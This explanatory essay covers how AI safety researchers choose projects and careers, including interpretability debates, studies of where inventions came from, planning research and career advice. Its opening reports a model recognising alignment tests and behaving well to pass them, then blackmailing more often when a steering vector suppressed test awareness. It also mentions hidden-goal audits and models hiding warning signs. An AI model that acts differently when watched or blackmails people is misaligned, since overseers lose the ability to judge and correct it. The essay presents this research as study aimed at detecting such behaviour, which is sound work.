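The team's main example uses activations. In 2025 Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

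Google DeepMind sets out the reasoning from the top:

- **Theory of change:** people need to be able to judge how well aligned future models are.
- **North Star:** stop models from acting differently when somebody tests them.
- **Proxy task:** take a current model that behaves this way and try to suppress the behaviour.
- **Comparative advantage:** the obvious solution is to write more realistic tests, but this is hard, partly because the model can recognise text written by another language model. Changing its activations avoids that difficulty.

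The simplest way to change them is with a steering vector. The researchers give the model two prompts, one saying that it is in a test and one saying that it is talking to a real user. They record the activations for each and subtract the second list from the first. The difference roughly represents the idea "this is a test". They then subtract it from the model's activations during the alignment tests, so that the model is less likely to treat them as tests.

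Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly about 8 per cent of the time with the vector removed. The true rate could be higher, because the method only partly solved the problem. SAEs did no better than this vector, which came from a single pair of prompts.

It could also be lower, because the vector might contain something besides the idea of a test, and subtracting it might push the model towards bad behaviour. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but thinks researchers need to check. One way would be to subtract the same vector when the model already seems to believe that it is talking to a real user. If the model behaves worse then too, the vector probably does more than hide the test. For the same reason, researchers shouldn't try many vectors and keep the one that produces the most bad behaviour. They also can't rely on what the model writes, because several vectors stopped it from mentioning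 tests without making it more likely to blackmail.

The project began with forward-chaining, although it looks like backchaining when set out like this. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, tried it, and found that the model blackmailed people more often. The chain from the theory of change justifies the project in retrospect.

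### Room for curiosity

The method allows projects to start without a proxy task. A researcher chooses a setting, such as the reasoning of the newest models, that seems important for several reasons, and follows her curiosity for a fixed time (the DeepMind team aims for two weeks). She then looks for a proxy task to confirm what she found. The task can be as simple as correctly predicting how the model will respond to some change. If she can't find one, she should move on, though she may extend the time once.

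Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin worked this way when they compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two models differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider an earlier step. When the researchers made the base model continue from "Wait", it was fairly good at reconsidering too. They guessed that training had mainly taught the model *when* to go back. They thought of a test for this only after exploring, and in it they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

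A strict time limit would stop some good projects. In another project, led by Christina Lu and supervised by Lindsey, researchers asked what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is. They tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. They needed this direction before they could ask measurable questions, such as whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak. A limit of two weeks, with one two-week extension, might have ended the project too soon. Google DeepMind accepts that starting with proxy tasks might have led nowhere. It thinks Lindsey's team can work under looser rules because the team studies new models before almost anyone else and has unusually good judgement, two advantages that a beginner lacks.

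### Where the two directions meet

The team is backchaining when it works from the theory of change to the North Star and then to the proxy task. It is closer to forward-chaining when it considers its own skills, studies today's models and tries the easiest method first. The proxy task connects the two approaches, so it has to be close enough to the goal to matter and practical enough for somebody to start work on it now.

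Nanda describes the choice as a series of filters. He starts with everything that might help, keeps what is on the critical path, then what suits interpretability researchers, and finally what they can study on current models. The order matters only because nobody can list every possible project, so where a researcher starts affects which ones she thinks of. The team periodically chooses promising areas and looks for projects within them, rather than repeating the full process for each project.

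The evidence that this works better is mostly the team's own experience. For example, the team says that its study of training records from Gemini 3 Pro was much less productive before it had a North Star in mind. This testimony is useful, but the team had no comparison group and chose its examples after seeing how the projects turned out.

### How a proxy can drift from its goal

When people work hard to improve a measure, it often stops measuring what they care about, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches models only when they write something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives people more carefully.

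The early SAE work had this problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, measured it on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. Someone who looked only at the first figure would have thought the method worked fairly well. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

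Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the new approach but considers drift its main weakness. The DeepMind team tells researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, to test under different conditions, and to replace a proxy that no longer tracks the goal. Amer replies that these are good habits but don't solve the problem. A researcher still has to notice when the proxy has stopped working, and she may lose months before she does.

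One partial answer is to keep a second proxy task in reserve. Suppose a researcher spends three months improving a lie detector. Its accuracy rises from 70 to 95 per cent on lies she instructed a model to tell, but only from 60 to 62 per cent on natural lies she never used during development. Most of her progress was specific to the first task. If the second figure had risen to 80 per cent, she would have good reason to continue. A second task can't reveal a flaw that both tasks share, such as using models too weak to lie well. Researchers cannot yet test future models, so some of this risk will remain.

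### Whether measurable results crowd out understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, objects that researchers are now trying both to learn how a model works and to improve some practical measure, such as how often a monitor catches deception. Practical improvement is much easier to measure, so it tends to determine which projects continue. Interpretability is also slower and more expensive than prompting a model. If the two have to compete on the same practical measure, research that produces understanding without an immediate gain will disappear.

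The essay's example is natural language autoencoders, a tool Anthropic announced in May 2026 that trains a language model to translate activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic says nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and the explanation may describe something that isn't there. For example, a monitor might report that a model was thinking about being tested when it wasn't. The essay concludes that the tool provides little real understanding and may be unsafe to rely on.

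This is a fair warning about the tool, but it doesn't show that the pragmatic approach is crowding out other work. To show that, we would need examples of promising projects that ended because simpler methods worked better. The decision on SAEs comes closer to being one, though the team kept using SAEs for the kind of discovery they were good at.

The DeepMind team answers this kind of worry by arguing that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Even this task was flawed, because the investigators' data included some obviously suspicious training documents, which let them partly solve it with a clever text search. The team also thinks most insights about today's models matter mainly for showing which methods work, because the models themselves will soon be out of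 date. So it partly accepts the essay's description but thinks the priority is right.

### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), published days after the DeepMind team's account, argues that people have given up on reverse-engineering too early. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, compares the alternatives to two ways of finding a bug in a program. A programmer can print a few values and guess what went wrong, or use a debugger to watch what the program is doing. The debugger often reveals several false assumptions at once. Similarly, full understanding could settle questions that a model's behaviour leaves open, such as whether it is secretly planning against its developers.

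Gao's other reason is that future AI may be very different from today's models. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail. He thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

He also argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers can look for a circuit, a small set of a model's parts that produces some behaviour, and then replace the activity of everything else with its average. If the behaviour survives, the circuit was enough to produce it. In 2022 researchers found a circuit that helps a small model choose the right name to complete a sentence. It used more than two dozen components with 64 channels each, over 1,500 in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

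The comparison is not quite fair, because his team trains new models designed to be easier to interpret, whereas the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Gao acknowledges this, and that his method cannot scale to the largest models. He hopes to produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and to use what he learns from it to do the same for GPT-2. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise. He takes this as a sign that plenty of progress is left to measure, but it also shows that full understanding is far away.

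One commenter thought it was impossible. A capable model contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. To be certain of the answer to even one question, a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If the aim is only to find stronger evidence than people have now, the commenter didn't see how it differed from the pragmatic approach. Another commenter answered that pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less. When they reveal a warning sign, developers train or select models to remove it, which encourages models that hide the sign. Better understanding might let developers correct the cause instead.

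Much of the disagreement is about how similar future systems will be to current ones. The DeepMind team expects the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar if they arrive soon, and it wants its work to be useful within about ten years. In an invented example, a pragmatic project has a 60 per cent chance of success if future systems are similar and a 5 per cent chance if they are not, while an ambitious project has a 10 per cent chance either way. If success at either would help equally, the pragmatic project is better when the chance of similarity is above about 9 per cent. If success at the ambitious project would help five times as much, that chance has to be above about 82 per cent. So two people who agree on how similar future systems will be can still choose differently if one expects more benefit from full understanding.

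Both camps want some people to do each kind of work, so the practical question is which kind the next researcher should do. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, in a field of hundreds. This fits the DeepMind team's impression that most interpretability researchers still prefer work driven by curiosity, though the team says it can't tell whether too many people work on full reverse-engineering.

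The 2026 findings on SAEs strengthen the case for checking a method against something other than its own training score. They have little bearing on Gao's circuits, which he tests differently. Evaluation awareness allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can repeat the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on each new model. If a simple steering vector keeps exposing behaviour that ordinary tests miss, partial understanding will have been enough for that purpose. If newer models recognise tests in ways that no simple vector can suppress, Gao's warning will be much more convincing.

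## What studies of research and planning show

Most of the evidence from inside AI safety is testimony from researchers who like the way they work. Researchers outside the field have traced the origins of inventions, compared search programs that pursue a goal with programs that ignore it, and asked volunteers to plan forward or backward. None of these studies tests backchaining against forward-chaining in AI safety, but each is relevant to part of the dispute.

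### Where new weapons came from

In the 1960s the US Defense Department wanted to know whether its research spending, about $10 billion between 1945 and 1963, had produced better weapons. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) describes how teams of scientists and engineers studied 20 systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. For each one, they worked backward in three stages:

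1. Compare the system with an older one that did roughly the same job, and list the science and technology that was new.
2. Ask the engineers who used each new idea where they got it, then ask that source the same question, until the trail reaches the originator.
3. Record each contribution as an "event", meaning a new idea together with the work that first tested it.

The teams documented 710 events. They classed 91 per cent as technology, such as a new material or device, and 9 per cent as science. In 61 per cent of events, the people doing the work were trying to meet the needs of a specific system, and in another 27 per cent, a more general technical need. The teams judged that 98 per cent of the science events also came from research with a practical mission. Basic research aimed at an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research, which scientists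 do to extend knowledge, took 20 years or more.

These figures seem to favour starting from the goal, although the engineers who did so often had a poor idea of what the goal would require. In at least three cases, including the LANCE missile, the department began development after being assured that all the necessary knowledge already existed. LANCE's engineers knew what the missile had to do, but they found many of the missing steps after development had started, when about 41 per cent of the project's events happened.

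The Defense Department's report also praises programmes that combined a definite goal with freedom over the method. Its main example is NAVAHO, a long-range missile programme. Nobody knew which guidance system would work, and each one required a different flight path and therefore a different engine, so the Air Force supported several approaches. NAVAHO failed by its original goal, because it never became an operational weapon, but other programmes made wide use of what its engineers learned.

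### Why a second study found the opposite

The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected research, commissioned its own study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) examined five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a chemical technique for trapping unstable molecules). About 70 per cent of the events it traced were "non-mission" research, done without a practical application in mind. This research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation appeared.

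The two studies used different time windows. TRACES traced some research back to the 1850s. Its history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with computers in the early 1950s. The Hindsight teams mostly went back only to 1945, although they accepted a few scientific events from as early as 1935. The Polaris missile entered service in 1960, so a window starting in 1945 covers only the 15 years before that. If Polaris followed the same pattern as the innovations in TRACES, most of the undirected research behind it would have happened too early for Hindsight to include.

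An invented example shows how much the start date matters. Suppose a radar introduced in 1960 depends on ten events. Six are undirected discoveries from before 1935, one is an undirected discovery from 1950, and three are directed projects from the 1950s. Someone who counts all ten will report that 70 per cent of the events were undirected. Someone who counts only the four events since 1945 will report 25 per cent.

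Comparing each weapon with its predecessor had a similar effect. Newton's laws are essential to a guided missile, but they were also essential to the bomb it replaced, so the comparison did not count them. The Hindsight teams could connect fewer than 16 per cent of their technological events to science done after 1935. The rest came from older theory, trial and error, or inventions that needed no scientific explanation. The report warns against using its findings to judge the value of the whole stock of knowledge. It notes that people who wanted a smaller amplifier could hardly have invented the transistor without knowing the physics of electrons in solids.

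A longer window introduces a bias of its own. The US military paid for very little research before about 1940, so tracing a weapon back that far will turn up few directed military projects, however well directed research works. And almost every invention depends on some old discovery, so tracing it back far enough will lead to undirected science. This shows that the discovery was necessary, but not that paying for more undirected research today would produce more inventions than paying for directed work.

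The choice of cases further widened the gap between the results. A missile that improves on an older missile mostly needs better parts, whereas the electron microscope was a new kind of instrument that drew on recent physics. The studies also classified events differently. Hindsight counted the development of a new material as technology, while TRACES might have counted the same work as non-mission research if nobody had a use in mind. Each study supported the kind of research its sponsor paid for, but these differences could have produced the disagreement even if everyone had been impartial.

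Both methods also depend on counting events, which is a poor measure of how important each one was. The transistor counts as one event, and so does a better way of welding aluminium for a howitzer. The Defense Department's report defends this by arguing that a transistor would be useless in a missile's computer if the other components were still large and unreliable. That is true, but the transistor, unlike the welding method, also made thousands of other devices possible.

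A safety researcher may find more use in the Hindsight report's finding that more than 85 per cent of the technological events happened after a group working on applications had said what was needed. The report also found that the researchers who met these needs usually took the technical initiative themselves. Similarly, in AI safety one group often identifies a weakness, such as models recognising when they are being tested, and researchers elsewhere use the skills they have to address it.

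### Medical advances and a failed replication

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps thought it was a mistake to apply lessons from weapons to medicine. For *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), they asked 40 physicians to list the most important advances in treating the heart and lungs, and another 40 to 50 specialists to vote on them. The top ten included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. They identified 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances depended on, such as blood typing and anaesthesia, and selected 529 key articles.

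Comroe and Dripps classed 62 per cent of the work as basic research, counting research as basic if it tried to discover the mechanism behind an effect. People often cite this figure in support of curiosity-driven science, but it would include a doctor who studied how a drug lowered blood pressure in order to treat her patients better. Their other main figure is more relevant here. In 41 per cent of the key articles, the researchers expressed no interest in a medical problem, but in the majority they at least mentioned one.

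Smith (1987), in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, criticised Comroe and Dripps's study as unscientific, partly because it did not explain how they had chosen their physicians. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They sent a questionnaire to 1,758 health workers, 45 per cent of whom replied, and easily produced a list of advances, with mechanical ventilation at the top.

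They had trouble deciding which knowledge had been essential. Doctors had known for some time that giving a mother steroids before a premature birth helps the baby's lungs, but the treatment became common only after researchers combined the results of earlier trials. The statistical method for combining trials was therefore essential to an advance in newborn care. If statistics counts as essential knowledge, it is hard to rule anything out. Comroe and Dripps had met a similar problem. Their outside reviewers chose an average of 8.4 key articles from each list, while they chose 6.7 from the same lists.

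Grant and colleagues concluded that the original study was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They replaced expert selection with a mechanical rule. For each of five advances, they collected recent papers, found the papers these cited, kept the most cited 5 per cent, and repeated the process until they had four generations of papers. Between 2 and 21 per cent of the research was basic, depending on the advance.

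The true figure for heart and lung medicine may not have been far below 62 per cent, since Grant and colleagues studied a different field, classified papers differently and warned readers not to make too much of their results. Their rule may also miss old discoveries that researchers still use but no longer cite. But when a change of method can move the answer from 62 per cent to 2 per cent, neither figure is a good basis for deciding how to do research.

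Like the examples of Newton and Darwin, all these studies start from successes and leave out the projects that led nowhere. A companion project to Grant and colleagues' report tried to avoid this by starting with research from 20 years earlier and following it forward. AI safety funders could do the same more easily, because they can record now how each applicant chose a project and check in five years who has used the results.

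### Searching without an objective

Computer scientists can count failures because they can run the same search many times. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested what happens when a program ignores its goal. Small neural networks each had to steer a simulated robot through a maze, and the program improved the networks by a process like natural selection, copying the best ones with random changes.

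The ordinary version scores robots by how close they finish to the exit. This works badly when the maze has a dead end near the exit. Robots that enter the dead end score well and have many descendants, while robots that start along the longer route that leads out finish further away and die out.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, rewards robots for ending up somewhere new:

1. Run each robot for a fixed time and record where it stops.
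2. Find the nearest stopping points of other robots, both in the current generation and in an archive of earlier ones.
3. Score the robot by its average distance from those points.
4. Add robots with unusually high scores to the archive, and breed the next generation from the high scorers.
5. Repeat until a robot happens to reach the exit.

For example, if a robot's three nearest neighbours stopped 2, 4 and 6 units away, its novelty score is 4. Once many robots have stopped in the dead end, any other robot that stops there scores almost zero, so the search has to spread into the rest of the maze.

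In a maze of medium difficulty, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the ordinary method about 56,000. In a harder maze with a more tempting dead end, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the ordinary method in 3 of 40.

This is strong evidence against always choosing whatever looks closest to the goal, but weaker evidence against backchaining. The ordinary program only measured the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring walls, and never worked back from the exit. A person with a map who traced the corridors backward from the exit would avoid the dead end. The losing robots are more like a research team that keeps improving a benchmark score after the score has stopped tracking what the team wants, as happened in the early work on sparse autoencoders.

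Novelty search loses its advantage when there are too many ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed part of the maze's outer wall, so robots could wander into empty space. Every new spot outside counted as novel, and novelty search rarely found the exit and did not clearly beat ordinary goal-directed search. Novelty search also wastes effort when the obvious direction is the right one. In an open room of 100 by 100 squares, a robot that heads for the exit needs fewer than 200 steps, while one that tries to visit a new square each time may have to cover most of the 10,000 squares.

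The experimenters also gave the program more guidance than its name suggests. They counted stopping in a different place as novel, which makes sense for a maze. Rewarding robots for spinning their wheels in new patterns would probably have been much less useful. A researcher who looks for "new" results has to make a similar choice. She could spend her career learning new facts about a language model, such as how it responds to every possible misspelling, so she needs some idea of which facts matter.

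### How people plan and solve problems

*Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* (Jooyoung Park, Fang-Chi Lu and William Hedgcock, 2017) reports five studies that tested the direction of planning more directly. People planned for goals such as an exam, either listing the steps in the order they would do them or starting with the last step and working back. Those who planned backward were more motivated, expected more success, felt less time pressure and performed better. The benefit appeared mainly for complex goals, and the researchers attributed it to people seeing the tasks involved more clearly.

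Backward planning may also make people more realistic about time. Jessica Wiese, Roger Buehler and Dale Griffin (2016), in *Backward Planning*, ran four experiments in which people planned a task backward, forward or in any way they liked, then predicted when they would finish. In all four, those who planned backward predicted later finishing times. In the experiment that compared predictions with actual finishing times, their predictions were less over-optimistic. Their answers suggested they had thought more about interruptions and other obstacles.

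One set of results showed more confidence and the other more caution, but they are compatible because the studies measured different things. For example, a student who realises she needs three weeks to revise may expect to finish later and also feel more certain of passing, because she now plans to start earlier.

In all these experiments, the planners already knew most of the steps. A student knows when the exam is and which chapters it covers, so planning backward mainly changes the order in which she thinks of the steps. A safety researcher who works back from "nobody releases a deceptive model" has to discover the steps, and may invent one that is impossible. The first group of *Baba Is You* players had this problem, and planning made them overconfident.

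Physics problems, by contrast, seem to suit working forward. *Expert and Novice Performance in Solving Physics Problems* (Jill Larkin, John McDermott and colleagues, 1980) describes experts who worked forward from the given facts and novices who worked backward from the unknown. Suppose a car starts from rest and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for 4 seconds, and the question is how far it goes. A novice starts with the distance, sees that she needs the average speed to find it, and then sees that she needs the final speed to find the average. An expert multiplies 3 by 4 to get a final speed of 12 metres per second, halves it to get an average of 6, and multiplies by 4 to get 24 metres.

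The expert's approach is faster, but a novice can't become an expert just by working forward. An expert works forward because she has solved many similar problems and recognises which calculation will help. Larkin and colleagues point out that experts do this on easy problems, where they know from experience that the obvious steps will lead to the answer. One of the detailed comparisons behind this work involved only one expert and one novice, so its exact figures may not apply to other people.

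Later teaching experiments suggest that a specific goal can get in the way of learning. In the early 1980s John Sweller and colleagues asked some students to solve problems for one particular quantity, and others to calculate as many quantities as they could. The second group developed the forward-working habits of experts more quickly. This supports Perez's advice that beginners should try things early. But a textbook problem contains only a few quantities, nearly all of them worth knowing how to calculate, whereas a beginner in AI safety can choose from thousands of experiments that would teach her very little.

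Most AI safety researchers are experts at some tasks and novices at others. Someone who has trained hundreds of models can often see which experiment to try next without working backward from a goal. But everyone is still a novice at controlling systems much more capable than people, which is why Arnold worried about relying on intuition.

### Unknown goals and a possible deadline

Lehman and Stanley's program could make tens of thousands of attempts, and a robot that got stuck did no harm. People trying to control the first AI system capable of taking over may have only one attempt.

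A deadline also lowers the value of slow discoveries. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that dangerous AI is at least nine years away and a 20 per cent chance that it is at least 20 years away. If directed research takes nine years to become useful, undirected research takes 20, and both are equally likely to succeed, a successful undirected project must be three times as valuable to be equally worthwhile. However, the lags in Project Hindsight come from weapons that took years to design and build, whereas a new way of testing a language model can come into use within months. A researcher should estimate the lag for her own kind of work before rejecting a project as too slow.

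The lack of an agreed goal is a problem for forward-chainers as well as backchainers. The maze program detected when a robot had reached the exit, a physics student can check her answer, and the Air Force could see how far a missile flew. Without a similar test, a forward-chainer in AI safety may not recognise the result she needs even if she finds it.

The findings are therefore most useful for smaller problems that do have a test of success, such as getting a model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks somebody is testing it. A researcher can state that goal clearly, try many approaches and measure how well each one works. If pursuing higher scores keeps leading her to the same dead end, she has good reason to try something unlike her earlier attempts. If she roughly knows the steps, planning backward may show her which ones she has forgotten and how long they will take.

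## Choosing a career by working back or working forward

Choosing a career resembles choosing a research project, but a bad choice usually wastes more time. A researcher may lose a weekend to a bad experiment but two years to a bad job. People can also try far fewer jobs than experiments, since twenty one-day experiments fit into a working month and twenty two-year jobs would fill a forty-year career.

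She can also start most experiments whenever she likes, but to start a job she needs an employer's offer, which depends on who else applies. But she keeps more from a disappointing job than from a failed experiment, because she still has the skills, contacts and reputation she built there, which careers advisers call *career capital*. Three years of managing people would help her in almost any organisation, though the same time spent learning one company's private software might not.

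### Two ways to find a next step

80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan*, part of the nonprofit's current guide for people who want to do good through their work, suggests starting with a broad "vision". The vision consists of one to five global problems and one to three types of role. The reader can then look in two ways for a next step, which usually lasts one to three years.

A person working backwards from a role she wants asks people in the field how somebody with her background could reach it fastest. She studies those who advanced unusually quickly and lists the career capital she would need. She can also look for a step that could rule the role out. An aspiring biotech researcher will probably need a PhD, for example, so applying for one soon shows how realistic the plan is.

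She works forwards by looking for fields that are growing quickly, opportunities that may not come again, and anything she already does that is going better than expected. She asks friends and colleagues what they have heard about, and applies for many jobs. 80,000 Hours says in *How to figure out your next career step* that its advisers often meet people agonising over which path is best when applying for jobs would have settled the question, because one offer would have stood out.

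The main argument for working forwards is that jobs within a path differ so much in impact. Suppose a job in pandemic policy is equally likely to be worth 4, 10 or 16 units of impact, and a job in nuclear policy 2, 8 or 14. Pandemic policy is better on average, but a random nuclear job beats a random pandemic job a third of the time. A person who gets one offer from each field and takes the better one gets 12 units on average, compared with 10 if she considers only pandemic policy.

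80,000 Hours recommends using both methods, but thinks most people work forwards by default and neglect working backwards. Its guide gives the example of Megan Cansfield, who studied Chinese in the United States and then in Beijing. She wanted to become an expert in international relations and advise on AI agreements between countries. Working backwards, she found that people often enter policy through think-tank internships and fellowships. Working forwards, she realised that living in China gave her less common options, and she got a job analysing Chinese social media for the US embassy. In 2025 she won a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. Her long-term goal helped her see the embassy job as a way into policy, although no plan made in advance would have included that job.

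### How far ahead to plan

80,000 Hours' older page *How useful are longer-term career plans?* gives arguments for and against making them. Against them, it says that people's preferences and the world's problems change more than people expect, and that most of the high-impact people 80,000 Hours' advisers know couldn't have predicted their current work ten years earlier. A detailed plan can also make someone miss a great opportunity that doesn't fit it.

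The main reason to plan a career is to build specialised career capital. Few people pick up contacts in biosecurity or experience in AI policy by accident, and reaching the top of a field usually takes years of work in one direction. Some early choices are also hard to undo. Time outside academia may make an applicant to a top PhD programme look less serious, so she needs to know early whether she wants to keep that path open. Somebody who only wants a comfortable life has less reason to plan, because general skills will probably get her a reasonably good job.

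The advisers report that some people plan too rigidly, or spend so long comparing distant options that they don't apply for anything. Others have never thought about which problems they want to work on, and move between fairly good jobs while missing the best ones. 80,000 Hours' *How to generate ideas for longer-term paths* adds that people who spend years building general career capital may lose touch with the problems they meant to use it on. Critics see a similar drift in forward-chaining research.

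80,000 Hours says its early material perhaps pushed the message "don't worry too much about long-term plans" too hard, and left some readers with a vague aim of building any career capital. Its current guide still allows a person who is extremely uncertain to skip the long-term vision and focus on good next steps. But it distinguishes this from "keeping your options open", which often means taking a prestigious job to put off the decision. Instead, it recommends testing paths she might want, then choosing one on a reasonable guess. It also recommends reviewing the plan every 6 to 24 months and having two alternatives ready, a nearby one in case the first choice fails and a fallback that pays the bills.

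These accounts come from people who asked for careers advice and probably worry about their careers more than most. The accounts show that both mistakes happen but not which is more common, and the organisation has no comparison group of similar people who planned differently.

### Building an aptitude

Holden Karnofsky prefers a set of useful measures to a single plan for reducing AI risk, and he takes a similar approach to careers. He suggests building an *aptitude*, a type of skill useful in many roles and causes, rather than aiming at a particular role. His examples include running organisations, communicating ideas to a particular audience, working inside government, software engineering and information security.

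One advantage of working forward is faster feedback. A person who wants one of the few jobs in AI governance may fail to get it because nobody is hiring that year, and learn little about whether she would be good at it. If she wants to become a good communicator, she can write for any audience and see how people respond. Karnofsky thinks two or three years are enough to get a fairly good idea of whether a kind of work suits someone. He guesses that a person with an excellent fit for independent research on big strategic questions would need about a year of full-time work, or two to three years at one day a week, to make several new and important points that people whose judgement she respects agree with.

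He thinks the gap between an outstanding and a mediocre person at one aptitude is usually larger than the average gap between aptitudes. His rule of thumb is to choose the aptitude for which the fewest people are more in demand than you.

This is mostly forward-chaining, although Karnofsky made his list by asking which skills could help with long-term goals. The method's weakness is that a person can keep improving at a skill without ever using it on the problem. One reader said the advice had made him feel he could carry on roughly as normal while working on a few skills, which he now thought was a bad plan. Karnofsky expects many people will never find a job directly focused on these goals. He thinks they can still help by donating, spreading ideas or being ready to switch jobs later, but those contributions are harder to check than progress in a skill.

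### Comparative advantage

A person's best career also depends on what other people can do. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* explains this with two people, Carlie and Dave, who could each do research or outreach. They would produce these units of impact:

| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both of them, they should both do it, for a total of 11. Suppose instead that a second person in either role would add nothing. If Carlie does research and Dave does outreach, they produce 2 + 4 = 6. If they swap, they produce 7 + 1 = 8.

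Dave should therefore do research, even though he is better at outreach and Carlie is better than him at both. Research is his comparative advantage because he gives up only 3 units by moving to it from outreach, while Carlie would give up 5.

Personal fit would instead favour outreach for Dave. 80,000 Hours defines personal fit as how productive someone would be in a job compared with the other people likely to take it. Dave is 57 per cent as productive as Carlie in outreach, but only half as productive in research.

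Dave's comparative advantage can change while his abilities stay the same. If Carlie is replaced by Erin, who would produce 6 units in research or 7 in outreach, the best arrangement puts Erin in research and Dave in outreach, for a total of 10 units. This works because Erin gives up only 1 unit by doing research. The other person also has to be willing to adjust. If Dave is paired with Carlie and insists on outreach, Carlie should do research and produce 2 units, because the outreach place is already filled.

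The calculation is easiest when two people know each other and are comparing the same two jobs. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and a man called Matt each considered running the organisation or earning money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and that Matt could earn more, so Todd ran it and Matt earned. This might have been right even if Todd, considered alone, would have done more good by earning.

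Most applicants don't know who else is available, so they can't fill in the table. One person who hires for a nonprofit thinks the idea of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps. Applicants had told the nonprofit that their comparative advantage was in some obscure task they did better than anyone else in the world, such as maintaining their company's database. But the world may need a mediocre designer at one organisation more than a brilliant database engineer at another. It makes more sense to apply and let the employer, who can see all the candidates, compare them. A software engineer who replied had won small prizes for writing but had little luck with engineering applications. He thought he was better at engineering than at writing, but because the community already had many engineers, he took these results as a sign that his comparative advantage might not be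 in engineering.

80,000 Hours suggests asking employers how much better an applicant would be than the next candidate, and what that candidate would do if rejected. Employers may not know or may not want to say, but even a rough answer is more informative than a guess about the whole labour market.

### Starting from importance

Other advisers start with the work that matters most and want good evidence before someone gives it up. 80,000 Hours considers starting from one's strengths slightly overrated, because some problems are far more pressing than others. It also warns that scoring options from 1 to 5 can hide these differences. A corporate job may score higher on skills, lifestyle and fit but be the worse choice if a nonprofit job would do many times as much good.

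An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum applied this reasoning to technical AI safety research. The author argued that people can't tell whether they would be very good at a career until they try it, so they should try careers in order of how much good they could do if they excelled. He put technical research first because only 100 to 200 people were doing it full-time, and because he thought other work on AI would achieve its purpose only if researchers eventually solved the technical problems. He was about 70 per cent confident that more than half of early-career people in the effective altruism movement should try technical research for a few months.

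Suppose a unit of technical research is worth ten times as much as a unit of policy work. Someone who would be average at research should then choose it even if she would be five times as good as the average person at policy. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* argues instead that people should put personal fit first, even if they end up working on a cause they don't consider a top priority. The disagreement depends on whether causes differ in value by a factor of ten or by something closer to the differences in ability between people.

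The archery-target model includes a similar claim about influence, that it falls by a factor of 5 to 10 with each ring outward from the decision-maker. Its author gave the figure in a comment, as notes for a later post, and offered no data for it. In the original post, he recalls a quote about a journalist who knew exactly which official in the Biden administration an article was meant to reach. The quote supports aiming at particular people but doesn't show how large the factor is.

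It would be difficult to measure. A researcher could compare how often governments adopt proposals from close advisers and from outside writers, but advisers may mostly back proposals that were going to succeed anyway. Influence also differs from counterfactual impact, because somebody else would hold the adviser's job if she didn't. And modest uncertainty about each step compounds over several steps. If each step reduces influence by a factor of 5, three steps reduce it by a factor of 125, but at a factor of 10 per step, they reduce it by a factor of 1,000.

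The exact figure matters when someone has to take a risk to get closer to the centre. Suppose a policy writer would have to give up writing to compete for an adviser's job, and would have no influence if she failed. If an adviser has ten times her current influence, the move raises her expected influence only if her chance of success is above 10 per cent. At five times the threshold is 20 per cent, and at twice it is 50 per cent. The model gives her a good reason to find out who makes a decision and whom they listen to, but not to risk her career on an estimate of the figure.

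### Advice that its author withdrew

In a note added to the essay on technical research in May 2023, its author wrote that he no longer endorsed its conclusion. He now thought most early-career people in the movement should try to contribute to AI governance, except those with exceptional talent for alignment research or a very strong fit for something else. He had come to see governance as more tractable and alignment research as less tractable. He still endorsed much of the reasoning, including the rule that people should pick the most important work and rule it out only for good reasons.

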